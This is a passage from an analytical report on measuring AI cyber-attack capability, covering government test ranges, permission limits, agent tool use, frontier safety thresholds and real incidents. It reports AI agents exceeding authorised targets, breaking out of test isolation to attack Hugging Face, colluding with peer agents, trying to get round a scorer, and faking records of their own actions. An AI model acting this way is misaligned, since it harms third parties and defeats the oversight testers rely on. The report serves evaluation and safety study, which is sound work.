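The circumstances were also unusual because AISI first gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts, as Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* describes. A system that has run out of permitted options may be more likely to try forbidden ones, so the rate in everyday work could be far lower. According to AISI, the main limitation is that the model may have noticed signs that the environment was simulated. This could have made it more careful, if it thought someone was watching, or less careful, if it thought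 nobody would get hurt.

OpenAI's own tests seem to show the opposite. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Both sets of results could be correct if Astra stays within clear boundaries more reliably than Sol but is more likely to exploit unclear ones. So neither OpenAI's 0% nor AISI's 29.2% measures how often Astra exceeds its authority in general.

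For someone worried about misuse, it matters most that the model could complete such an attack at all, since a criminal would ask for it. The rate of unrequested attacks matters more to a company that plans to let Astra work unsupervised, which would need to measure that rate with its own instructions, permissions and filters. AISI notes that OpenAI's standard safeguards are meant to block this behaviour, but suggests that isolation and monitoring may also be necessary.

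### Test networks with and without defenders

Many test networks, including AISI's 32-step range The Last Ones, have no active defenders. Mythos 5 completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. AISI also tested the model on Doing Life, a similar range with antivirus software on every machine, old protocols disabled and tamper-proof network traffic. As of June 2026, no model had completed Doing Life, although the best attempts reached step 21 of 23.

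The comparison suggests that basic security measures help, but it doesn't show by how much because the two networks differ in other ways. A cleaner experiment would run the same network with and without each measure. AISI described the Doing Life result as further support for the claim that models can follow an attack path planted by the designers through a small network with baseline security. This seems slightly generous, since no model had reached the end of that path.

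Anthropic's system card includes AISI's warning that its test networks are small, have no active defenders, and record detections without acting on them. The models also receive a starting point and an objective, so they don't have to choose a target or break in. AISI concluded only that Mythos 5 could attack small business networks with weak security once it had access.

Both Astra models solved Zero Energy in every run they completed. It had stronger protection and no planted path, but Help Net Security reports that no people or AI systems responded to the intrusion. AISI had also turned off some of Windows' protection for stored passwords because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the network had no cloud services or real users.

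A configuration error also gave the models an advantage by letting them reach internal systems from the start, though without login credentials. Mathur writes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI plans to test future versions from both outside and inside the network.

An undefended network can also hide differences between attackers. The median successful run took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, but both had a success rate of 100%. Suppose a security team detects and stops intruders at a constant rate $\lambda$ of 0.1 per hour, or once every ten hours on average. The chance of an attack lasting $t$ hours without detection is

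$$e^{-\lambda t}$$

That gives about 21% for the faster model and 1.4% for the slower one. The detection rate is invented, and a faster attack might also be noisier. Still, the example shows that speed and stealth can matter a lot on a defended network, and a success rate from an undefended network doesn't measure speed or stealth.

The NCSC says the Zero Energy results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC also notes the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. A test without defenders may be fairly realistic for an organisation with nobody watching its network at night.

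OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version has stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The difference is relevant to what a customer could do with the model, but neither the safeguards nor AISI's test can show how the model would perform against a security team.

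Tests on real products avoid some of the problems with simulated networks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tasks that target current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted vulnerabilities. Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy tasks, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and on 30% of the medium ones, up from 15%. The quality of the software is more realistic in these tests, but no security staff are defending the products in the laboratory.

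### Limiting what a system can reach

Since it is hard to establish what a model can't do, a company might try to control risk by limiting what the system can access. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the evaluator Apollo Research, propose this for "loss of control", where people can no longer effectively direct or stop an AI system. They argue that researchers don't yet understand well enough which capabilities and propensities cause it, so policymakers should start with three external factors.

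The *deployment context* is the system's intended use and operating environment. The other two factors are its affordances and its permissions to use them. An assistant that schedules meetings might have email as an affordance, but permission only to draft messages, not send them. Stix and colleagues recommend asking whether each affordance is necessary, considering every action it could enable, and granting only the permissions the task requires. They also warn that future systems may manipulate users into granting more.

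This approach is attractive because a company doesn't need a precise capability score to decide that a scheduling assistant shouldn't have access to the payroll. But the company still needs some idea of what the system can do in order to list the actions that an affordance could enable. Internet access lets a weak system read web pages, while a stronger one may be able to attack the software that those pages run on. Combinations of permissions are also a problem, because two permissions may be harmless separately and dangerous together, as in Spera's proof.

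An instruction is also different from a technical barrier. According to OpenAI, agents in one AISI test were meant to stay within a simulated network, but they had live internet access and no explicit rules about using it. AISI said the missing rules may have contributed to an incident in which agents acted outside the test. Clearer rules might have helped, but the results for Astra suggest they wouldn't stop every attempt. Disconnecting the internet would be more reliable, provided the isolation holds.

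Testers have to examine the whole system to check such limits. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) advises evaluators to access a system as its users do, with the same tools, filters, memory and external connections. The test environment should reproduce what the tools return but remain isolated from live services. The guidance gives the example of a customer-service system that can issue refunds. A model's tendency to invent facts is a nuisance in conversation, but it could cause this system to pay the wrong person.

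This is sensible advice for a company deploying a product, but it isn't enough for testing dangerous capabilities. A test through the normal user interface includes the safeguards, so it can't show what someone with stolen weights could do. Singapore AISI also acknowledges that results depend too much on context to compare easily across deployments. Two banks may use the same model and get different results because only one lets it approve payments. To learn whether the permission caused the difference, a tester would need to run one bank's system with and without it.

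The main objection to controlling risk through permissions is that permissions can change much faster than anyone repeats the tests. A customer can connect a new database in minutes, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took more than 15 hours. Ten permissions that can each be on or off give $2^{10}$, or 1,024, combinations. At $168 per run, testing each combination once would cost about $172,000 and provide little evidence about reliability.

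Safeguards change quickly too. Anthropic altered one of Fable 5's safeguards within two days of publishing the system card, and calls its Fable 5 results on harmful requests a snapshot of early June 2026. Later that year, it released Claude Opus 5 with the same cyber safeguards, except that they allowed some searching for vulnerabilities in source code. Fable 5.1 had similar safeguards. Economic pressure will probably loosen permissions too, since Stix and colleagues expect companies to want to use AI systems for more complex and higher-stakes work.

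Testers can skip most combinations by testing the broadest set of permissions that a company is willing to grant. If extra permissions never make the system less capable, a narrower set can't be more dangerous than the broadest one. This assumption is usually reasonable, though extra tools can sometimes confuse a model. If it holds, the company could change permissions freely within the tested set and repeat the tests before going beyond it. The harder problem is that the company may not know which permissions its system has, because a customer could connect it to a payroll database without telling the company.

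## Records of deployed systems and incidents

Some of the connections that customers make without telling a model's developer still leave public traces. Download counts, misuse reports and incident investigations describe real combinations of models, tools, people and targets, including combinations that no tester thought of. Their main weakness is that an attack only enters the public record if somebody notices it and then reports it. If $N$ attacks happen, the expected number on record is

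$$N_{\text{public}} = N \times P(\text{noticed}) \times P(\text{reported} \mid \text{noticed})$$

If there are 100 attacks in a year, and victims notice 20% of them and report half of those, the public learns of 10. If the public learns of 20 the next year, attacks may have doubled, or victims may have become twice as good at noticing them.

### Which tools people give to agents

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) studies public tools that AI agents can use through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to other software. A developer publishes an MCP "server", a small program that offers one or more tools for tasks such as searching a database or sending an email.

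Stein searched GitHub and Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, and found 73,338 candidate servers. Stein then removed duplicates, projects that no user had starred, entries without clearly described tools, and anything that a language model judged not to be a real server. This left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the tools into three types: perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which change something outside the system, for example by editing a file or sending money. Fourteen people checked 100 tools each and agreed with the model's classification 81% of the time.

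Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. (A caption in AISI's summary of the study gives the starting figure as 24%.) Most of the increase came from general tools that let a system control a web browser or a whole computer. Only 36% of the published tools are action tools, so counting published tools instead of downloads would give a very different impression of what agents do.

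Neither figure measures use directly. Stein had download counts for only 3,854 of the servers, and these count installations, not how often agents call a tool. A company that sets up a new virtual machine for every job might download the same server a thousand times, while someone who installs it once and uses it every day adds one download. The study also treats each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. If a server has nine tools for reading files and one for deleting them, and everybody installs it to delete files, the study will still classify only 10% of its use as action.

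The download counts also leave out private tools, remotely hosted servers and the ready-made connectors in chat products. Stein accepts that the counts may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. Smithery's records of actual use offer a partial check. Software and IT tools made up about 80% of use on Smithery and 90% of downloads in the main data, so the downloads seem to overrepresent developers, but not by a large margin.

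Even the number of tools found depends on the search method. Mitchell (2026), in *Island flags security concerns in nearly half of MCP servers*, reports that the company Island examined 475,865 tools in 33,563 server builds. The two studies used different methods, so the difference between their totals doesn't measure growth.

For judging dangerous capabilities, the most important information missing from the data is which model called a tool, with what permissions, and against what target. The number of servers with payment tools grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, but this count doesn't distinguish a tool that can spend £5 from one that can empty a company's account.

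The study is still useful for deciding what to test. A tester who withheld browser control in late 2024 could have argued that few agents had it, but that argument would be weak now. Tools are also becoming easier to make. In February 2026, 62% of new servers showed signs of AI assistance, up from 6% in January 2025. If agents start to build their own tools as needed, as Stein notes, public registries will no longer be a good guide to what agents can access.

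### An espionage campaign that used Claude

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's software that lets Claude work on a computer, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

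Anthropic estimates that the AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. However, the operation had at least five parts, and the report does not include the comparisons that would show how much each one mattered:

| Part | Contribution, according to Anthropic | Missing comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Found weaknesses, wrote and tested exploits, tried stolen passwords, sorted stolen data | The same group with a weaker model, or with none |
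| Ordinary security tools | Did the scanning, password cracking and code analysis, mostly with open-source programs | Claude without these programs |
| The group's own scaffold | Split attacks into innocent-looking tasks, kept track of progress, connected Claude to the tools | Claude with a standard scaffold |
| Human operators | Chose targets, misled Claude about the purpose, approved the main steps | The same system with beginners in charge |
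| Targets | Had exploitable flaws, and passwords that worked on several systems | The defences of the organisations that resisted and of those that didn't |

The estimate that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work is uncertain. Anthropic inferred it from the speed, volume and pattern of requests, and could only see what the group did through Claude, so the estimate omits any planning or hacking the operators did elsewhere. As an invented example, if Claude did 85 hours of the visible work and people did 15, Claude's share would be 85%. Another 50 hours of work by the operators that Anthropic couldn't see would lower it to 57%.

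The share of the work an AI does in an attack also doesn't measure how much it contributed to the result. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, while an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. Those minutes could have been essential if the operator threw out bad leads, but they added almost nothing if the operator approved everything automatically. There were bad leads to throw out, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have passwords that didn't work. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

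The intrusions don't establish a success rate for Claude. Five successes against 30 organisations would be 17%, but the report doesn't give the exact number of successes, how hard the group tried in each case, or how well each organisation was protected.

Anthropic also concludes that less experienced groups could now potentially carry out such large attacks. The campaign is weak evidence for that, because by Anthropic's account GTG-1002 was well resourced and professionally coordinated, and built its own scaffold. It seems to support the narrower conclusion that a skilled group with Claude did not need much custom malware to break into several important organisations.

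Outsiders can check very little of Anthropic's report. It doesn't name the victims or include the attackers' network addresses or file signatures, which other security teams could have looked for in their own logs. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in its conclusion that defenders should use AI more. That interest is a reason to want an independent investigator to examine the victims' logs and the full transcripts before anyone relies on the 80 to 90% figure, though it isn't a reason to think the campaign didn't happen.

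Misuse reports are also biased towards models whose developers can watch how people use them. A catalogue entry for Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026 lists more than 30 groups. No developer can compile a similar list for an open-weight model that attackers run on their own computers. A closed model could therefore appear in far more reports than an open one even if criminals used both equally.

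### A test that was not isolated

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must attack a piece of software through a specific flaw. The company launched tens of thousands of agents with some safeguards off to measure the models' full abilities. It intended each agent to work alone, without open internet access.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate through a shared internal service, and that about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried out the investigation over six days at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents got from the test environment to the internet and then into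 Hugging Face, where they went from initial access to administrator-level access in several parts of the infrastructure in under 13 hours.

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events but at first did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI had records of its agents but didn't connect them to the attack until July 20, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it. If the two companies had not compared evidence, the incident might now appear in two unconnected records, one of an attack by an unknown model and one of a test that went wrong inside OpenAI.

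The agents had therefore obtained partners and open internet access, which is a large example of reachable capabilities. Their real setting no longer matched the one OpenAI had specified.

The benchmark's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved. METR explains that, contrary to OpenAI's intention, many tasks were probably impossible because the flaw did not allow the required attack. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Agents that could not succeed in the intended way kept looking for other ways. They also wrongly assumed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had got the answer, and they spent much of their effort trying to get round this nonexistent check.

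Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. Agents had already used the shared service to leave each other messages in May, and in late June they gained administrator access to it. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI later blocked the routes it knew about and resumed testing on July 7, but agents found new ones within days. To report the conditions of a test accurately, testers evidently have to check the logs while it runs, not just copy the conditions from the plan.

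OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The instructions had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access (Tarre, *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*, 2026), but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the environment online (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). The description of the setting was therefore wrong from the beginning, whereas OpenAI's agents had to get past several controls first.

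Incident databases can easily lose this distinction. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, attributes the access to a "malfunction" of Anthropic's models, and the malfunction to the misconfigured environments. But a model may be working as its operators intended when it attacks a system they have told it is a practice target. A researcher who counted malfunctions in such a database would count some human mistakes as model faults.

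### Many copies as one attacker

Testers usually report what one agent can do. METR concluded that the agents in the Hugging Face incident together reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. One reason is that some agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own task so that others could use the results. A lone agent that can't continue after such an experiment gains nothing from it.

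METR qualifies this conclusion, saying that the difficulty of the milestones is hard to judge without more experiments. In the period METR examined, the agents never found the general method of cheating they were looking for, and some of their coordination may have been a distraction.

A simple model shows why communication could matter so much. Suppose that an attack has $k$ steps, and that each agent independently has a probability $p$ of finding a way through any one step. If $n$ agents work separately, at least one of them has to solve every step itself, and the group's chance of success is

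$$P_{\text{separate}} = 1-(1-p^k)^n$$

If the agents share every solution, it is enough for someone to solve each step:

$$P_{\text{shared}} = \left(1-(1-p)^n\right)^k$$

If an attack has three steps and each agent has a 1% chance of completing each step, 1,200 agents have about a 0.12% chance of success working separately and over 99.99% if they share their progress. The real advantage of sharing is certainly smaller. Copies of the same model tend to get stuck in the same places, so 1,200 copies don't give 1,200 independent chances, and METR found that the agents' coordination sometimes broke down into conflict. Still, testers who ran 1,200 isolated agents could conclude that an attack was nearly impossible when a communicating group of the same size would usually succeed.

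Communication also affects propensity. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. Agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but were also inclined to help their "peers". OpenAI had trained the main model to collaborate with other agents, which may have contributed. Testing agents one at a time would not have measured this effect, because whether an agent joined depended partly on what the others were doing.

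It seems best to treat the agents and their message board as one large system, even though nobody designed it. A description of such a system has to include the number of copies, what they can share, and the computing budget. Testers could measure what cooperation adds by giving the same number of agents the same tasks and tokens in a sealed simulation, once with a message board and once without. They would also need to count successes for the whole group, since an agent that gives up its own task to help the others would otherwise count as a failure.

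### What one incident can prove

An incident proves that the outcome was possible for that system in that setting. AISI reaches about the same conclusion from its own incident, in which agents acted against real targets during a test, and calls the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new". An incident is better evidence that a system can break into a real company than a result from any simulated network, because the target is known to be realistic. It doesn't show that the same system could break into a better-defended company.

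An incident also does not show how often something happens. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found the three incidents in six of them, or about one run in 23,500. AISI ran one challenge 122 times and found unsanctioned action in 10 runs, or 8%, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*.

AISI's rate is about 1,900 times Anthropic's, although the company's Mythos 5 model was involved in both sets of incidents. Much of the difference probably comes from which runs each organisation counted. Anthropic's total includes every run in which Claude could have reached the internet, and in most of them it may never have had access to a real target. If only 600 of those runs (an invented figure) offered an opportunity similar to AISI's challenge, Anthropic's rate would be 1%.

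The Hugging Face incident is even harder to turn into a rate. The 700 attackers read the same messages and built on each other's work, so for estimating how often such attacks happen, the incident is closer to one observation than to 700. If OpenAI had run the whole evaluation again, another 700 agents might have joined an attack, or none might have.

Some incidents also nearly went unrecorded. The State of AI reports that, according to Anthropic, two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusions, which began in April. Anthropic found them only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. Three organisations are too few to estimate a detection rate, but these cases show that a lack of reported intrusions is weak evidence that none took place.

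An incident also doesn't show which component was necessary. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. These percentages don't show that the attack required the research model, because they depend on how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched, and Sol agents also carried out some of the intrusion. To find out, someone would have to repeat the evaluation in a simulation with Sol alone.

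OpenAI has since run preliminary tests on ExploitGym in which models tried to compromise infrastructure less often, by a factor of up to 100 or more, when they used the scaffold and system prompt from OpenAI's products. This is good evidence that the scaffold and prompt strongly affected how likely the models were to attack, but not that they reduced the models' ability to do so. OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to use the message board, so a test with small budgets might have missed the behaviour.

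A full reconstruction may never be possible. OpenAI deactivated the research model after the incident, and METR could not run it. METR also had to rely heavily on AI agents to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts, and it found that their work was often unreliable. The transcripts themselves are not entirely trustworthy, because in about 7% of them agents had faked part of the record of their own actions. The fakes METR found were small and obvious tests, but more skilful ones would be harder to find.

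In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach describes how the companies revised their statements about the incident over the summer. One edit replaced a firm claim about answer keys with a more cautious statement about apparent connections, and OpenAI added that its agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services. Anyone who uses such an incident as evidence should therefore give the date of the account they rely on.

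The agents' motive is still disputed. An early report by Fortune (2026) said they were looking for answers to the benchmark, and OpenAI's technical report gives a similar explanation. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Their motive does not affect whether they were capable of the attack, but it matters for preventing another one. Keeping the answers off the internet would remove much of the reason to attack if the agents wanted answers, but they might have attacked anyway if they wanted to understand the scorer.

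## How company thresholds and laws write capabilities down

Companies have to decide how careful to be with a model before an incident happens. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve companies that had published safety frameworks. These typically set *thresholds*, capability levels at which the company takes additional measures, such as tighter security or restricted access. We can read a threshold as a specification and check whether it covers who the model helps, with what tools, compared with what baseline, against what defences, to what end and how reliably.

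### What six descriptions specify

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for each type of danger. A model at the "High" level could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI commits to having adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level could create an unprecedented kind of threat, and OpenAI also requires safeguards while it is still developing the model.

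Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company rewrote in February 2026, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels", and the one in the table comes from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. "Open" means that the threshold's own wording doesn't settle the point.

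| Threshold | Who gets help | Tools | Baseline | Defences | Outcome | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological and chemical High | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | Open | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | Open | Creating known threats | Open ("meaningful" assistance) |
| OpenAI, cyber Critical, first route | Nobody, since no human intervenes | "Tool-augmented", but no list of tools | Open | "Hardened" systems | Working exploits for unknown flaws in "many" critical systems | Open |
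| OpenAI, cyber Critical, second route | Someone who supplies only a high-level goal | Open | Open | "Hardened" targets | A novel attack, planned and carried out from start to finish | Open |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Open | Open | Open | Making and using known weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Open ("significant" help) |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | For example, moderately resourced teams with expert support | Open | Open | Open | Making and using novel weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | Open ("significant" help) |
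| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | Open | Open | Implied by "additional" harm, but not named | Open | High-impact cyberattacks that add harm on a severe scale | Open ("sufficient" uplift) |

None of the six descriptions includes a computing budget or a success rate. A system that needs a billion tokens per attack could meet the same description as one that needs a million, although far more people could afford the second.

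OpenAI fills some of these gaps in its rules for testing. It aims to test with the highest settings, the best scaffolds currently available and a version of the model that almost never refuses. If it plans to release the weights, it also aims to fine-tune the model for testing. The rules therefore specify the tools more fully than the table suggests, but the tools change whenever someone builds a better scaffold.

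OpenAI's biological High threshold has an unusually clear baseline, the tools of 2021. Because this baseline is fixed, a series of small improvements is measured by its total effect. The control group in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial was close to this baseline, with internet access but no AI tools. But a comparison with 2021 can't show how much harm OpenAI would prevent by withholding a model today, since a novice could use another company's model.

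Under a separate provision, OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases an equally dangerous system with weaker safeguards. It must first judge that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The online commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the High threshold for cyber capabilities as vague. That threshold concerns "automating" attacks or the discovery of vulnerabilities, but according to the commentary, AI could help human attackers enormously before it automates their work. The commentary also describes the Critical threshold as extremely high.

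General wording can cover dangerous models that a specific threshold would miss. Suppose a company defined its threshold as a 10% success rate on 20 machines with 50 million tokens. A dangerous model might score 9%, or the test network might be out of date within a year. But general wording makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the company has kept its commitment. A reasonable compromise would be for the company to set a general threshold and publish a specific test and cut-off before it sees the results.

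### Turning success rates into levels

The choice of cut-off can matter as much as the test. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* proposes choosing a success rate in advance, such as 10%, and then plotting the system's success rates against task difficulty. The system's level is then the difficulty at which the curve crosses the chosen rate.

Suppose a system succeeds on 95% of easy tasks, 60% of medium ones, 12% of hard ones and 2% of expert ones (invented figures). Its level is "hard" with a cut-off of 10%, but only "medium" with a cut-off of 50%. Even 10% is too strict for an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts, because that attacker would have about an 87% chance of completing a typical expert task. The cut-off should therefore depend on how many failures the attacker in the threat model can tolerate.

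A level in one skill also isn't a risk by itself. Irregular points out that an attacker can usually carry out a threat through several different combinations of capabilities. If $c_i$ is the system's level in skill $i$, and $r_{ij}$ is the level that combination $R_j$ requires, the system poses the threat when

$$\exists j \;\; \forall i \in R_j : \; c_i \ge r_{ij}$$

One combination of skills is enough, but the system needs every skill in it. For autonomous attacks on large companies, Irregular considers the ability to write targeted phishing emails irrelevant on its own. It becomes much more worrying if the system also has basic skill in exploiting flaws and moving between machines.

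### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

OpenAI's decision about GPT-6 Astra took less than a month. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, based on expert assessments and several days of internal tests. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the threshold. OpenAI made the designation on September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026).

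Benchmarks alone could not show whether Astra met the threshold. The threshold concerns unknown flaws, but Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench came from 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and the model received a description and the repair for each one. The score may also be too high because Astra had seen old vulnerabilities in training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a task in which the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one it recalled.

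OpenAI then built a second test from 20 V8 flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. This result is closer to what the threshold describes, but it still involves only one piece of software.

The expert-led tests were more relevant. Astra built an attack that ran commands on a computer when its browser opened a web page, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a hardened operating system. These results match the threshold well in some respects and less well in others:

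| Wording of the threshold | Evidence that OpenAI described | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits for unknown flaws | New flaws in V8, a browser and an operating system | Very little |
| "Hardened" | A hardened browser and operating system | How much protection counts as hardened |
| "Many" real-world critical systems | A browser and an operating system | Whether Astra could do the same to other kinds of system |
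| "Without human intervention" | A summary that no person needs to guide "each step" | Whether occasional guidance is compatible with the threshold |

The third row depends on judgement. Suppose the testers had picked two hardened systems at random and Astra had broken into both. If Astra could break into a share $p$ of all such systems, the chance of this result would be $p^2$, which is at least 5% for any $p$ above about 22%. The result would therefore be compatible with Astra failing against more than three quarters of hardened systems, though 22% of the world's hardened systems might still count as "many".

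*Path to Astra* gives no score at which a model becomes Critical, and OpenAI's framework allows for "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence. The judgment seems reasonable here because browsers and operating systems are among the most carefully protected software, and mistakenly designating a model Critical mainly causes defenders some inconvenience. This discretion would be more worrying if a company used it to decide that a model had not reached a threshold.

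The September documents also omit "tool-augmented" from the threshold, either because they paraphrase it or because OpenAI was already revising it. The omission probably didn't change the practical meaning. Read literally, the new wording attributes the ability to the model alone, but OpenAI's summary adds "with the right tools and access".

It is less clear whether OpenAI did what the framework requires. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI should halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it was still rewriting the framework on August 18, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

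OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and held back a large training run until August 28, when it said new security requirements were in place. The designation came four days later. Whether this counts as a halt depends partly on whether a model "reaches" a level when it gains the ability, when the company can no longer rule the ability out, or when the company announces its conclusion.

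### Biology, where refusals can decide the result

OpenAI also treated Astra as High in biology, where it published a cut-off for each of its four tests. Three of the cut-offs roughly match the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and the tacit knowledge cut-off comes from experts' most common answers:

| Test | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
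| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

The tacit knowledge test has 60 questions, so these figures correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals or partial refusals. Astra is below the cut-off if those 16 count as failures and above it if they count as successes. Leaving them out would also put Astra above the cut-off, at about 86%. Counting refusals as successes is cautious, because it assumes the model knew every answer it withheld.

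The result also depends on which tests are used. OpenAI is considering retiring the tacit knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench because models may have become too good at them for the scores to be informative. Without those two tests, Astra would have passed one of two cut-offs rather than three of four.

The larger gap is between the tests and the threshold, which concerns whether novices do better with the model than with the tools of 2021. These four tests include neither. OpenAI assumes that laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for novices, and that a model which answers experts' troubleshooting questions could help them overcome it. The trials with human users give reasons to doubt that such scores predict results in a laboratory. OpenAI calls the High designation precautionary and accepts that further laboratory studies might change it.

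To test for Critical biological capability, OpenAI used four tests of designing or predicting biological changes, and Astra scored below the cut-off on all of them. OpenAI describes three of the cut-offs as difficult to set, and chose them with the help of internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra's score of 0.40 on one protein test, against a cut-off of 0.60, is therefore weaker evidence of safety than the precise figures make it seem.

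### A proposal to measure the model alone

OpenAI was still using the same levels in November 2026. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the company rated this specialised model Critical, up from High for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber. OpenAI said GPT-6 Cyber had helped to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. It also said its researchers had used the model to find 81 serious flaws in Firefox. Because these figures cover only two pieces of software, they are much better evidence that the model can find "many" flaws than that it can find flaws in "many" systems.

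Later that month, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a very different kind of threshold. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its logarithm is the average surprise per token:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model assigned to each token $x_i$ based on the tokens before it, and a lower score means better prediction. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), GPT-4 scored about 0.91 on OpenAI's data, and Pachocki associates scores below 0.8 with major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. He wants developers to agree not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can monitor AI behaviour better. Eight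 days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presented a starting point for shared safety standards.

Customers can't change a model's perplexity by adding a tool, which makes it attractive as a measure but also a poor guide to what an attacker could do. Sonnet 4 had the same perplexity when it succeeded on 3 of Singer and colleagues' 40 networks as when it succeeded on 37. Pachocki himself acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning improves a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. thezvi adds in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, although they came out almost three years apart and most of the progress between them came from later training and reasoning. Perplexity could help companies decide when to run more tests, but it can't replace those tests.

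### How the European rules divide up a risk

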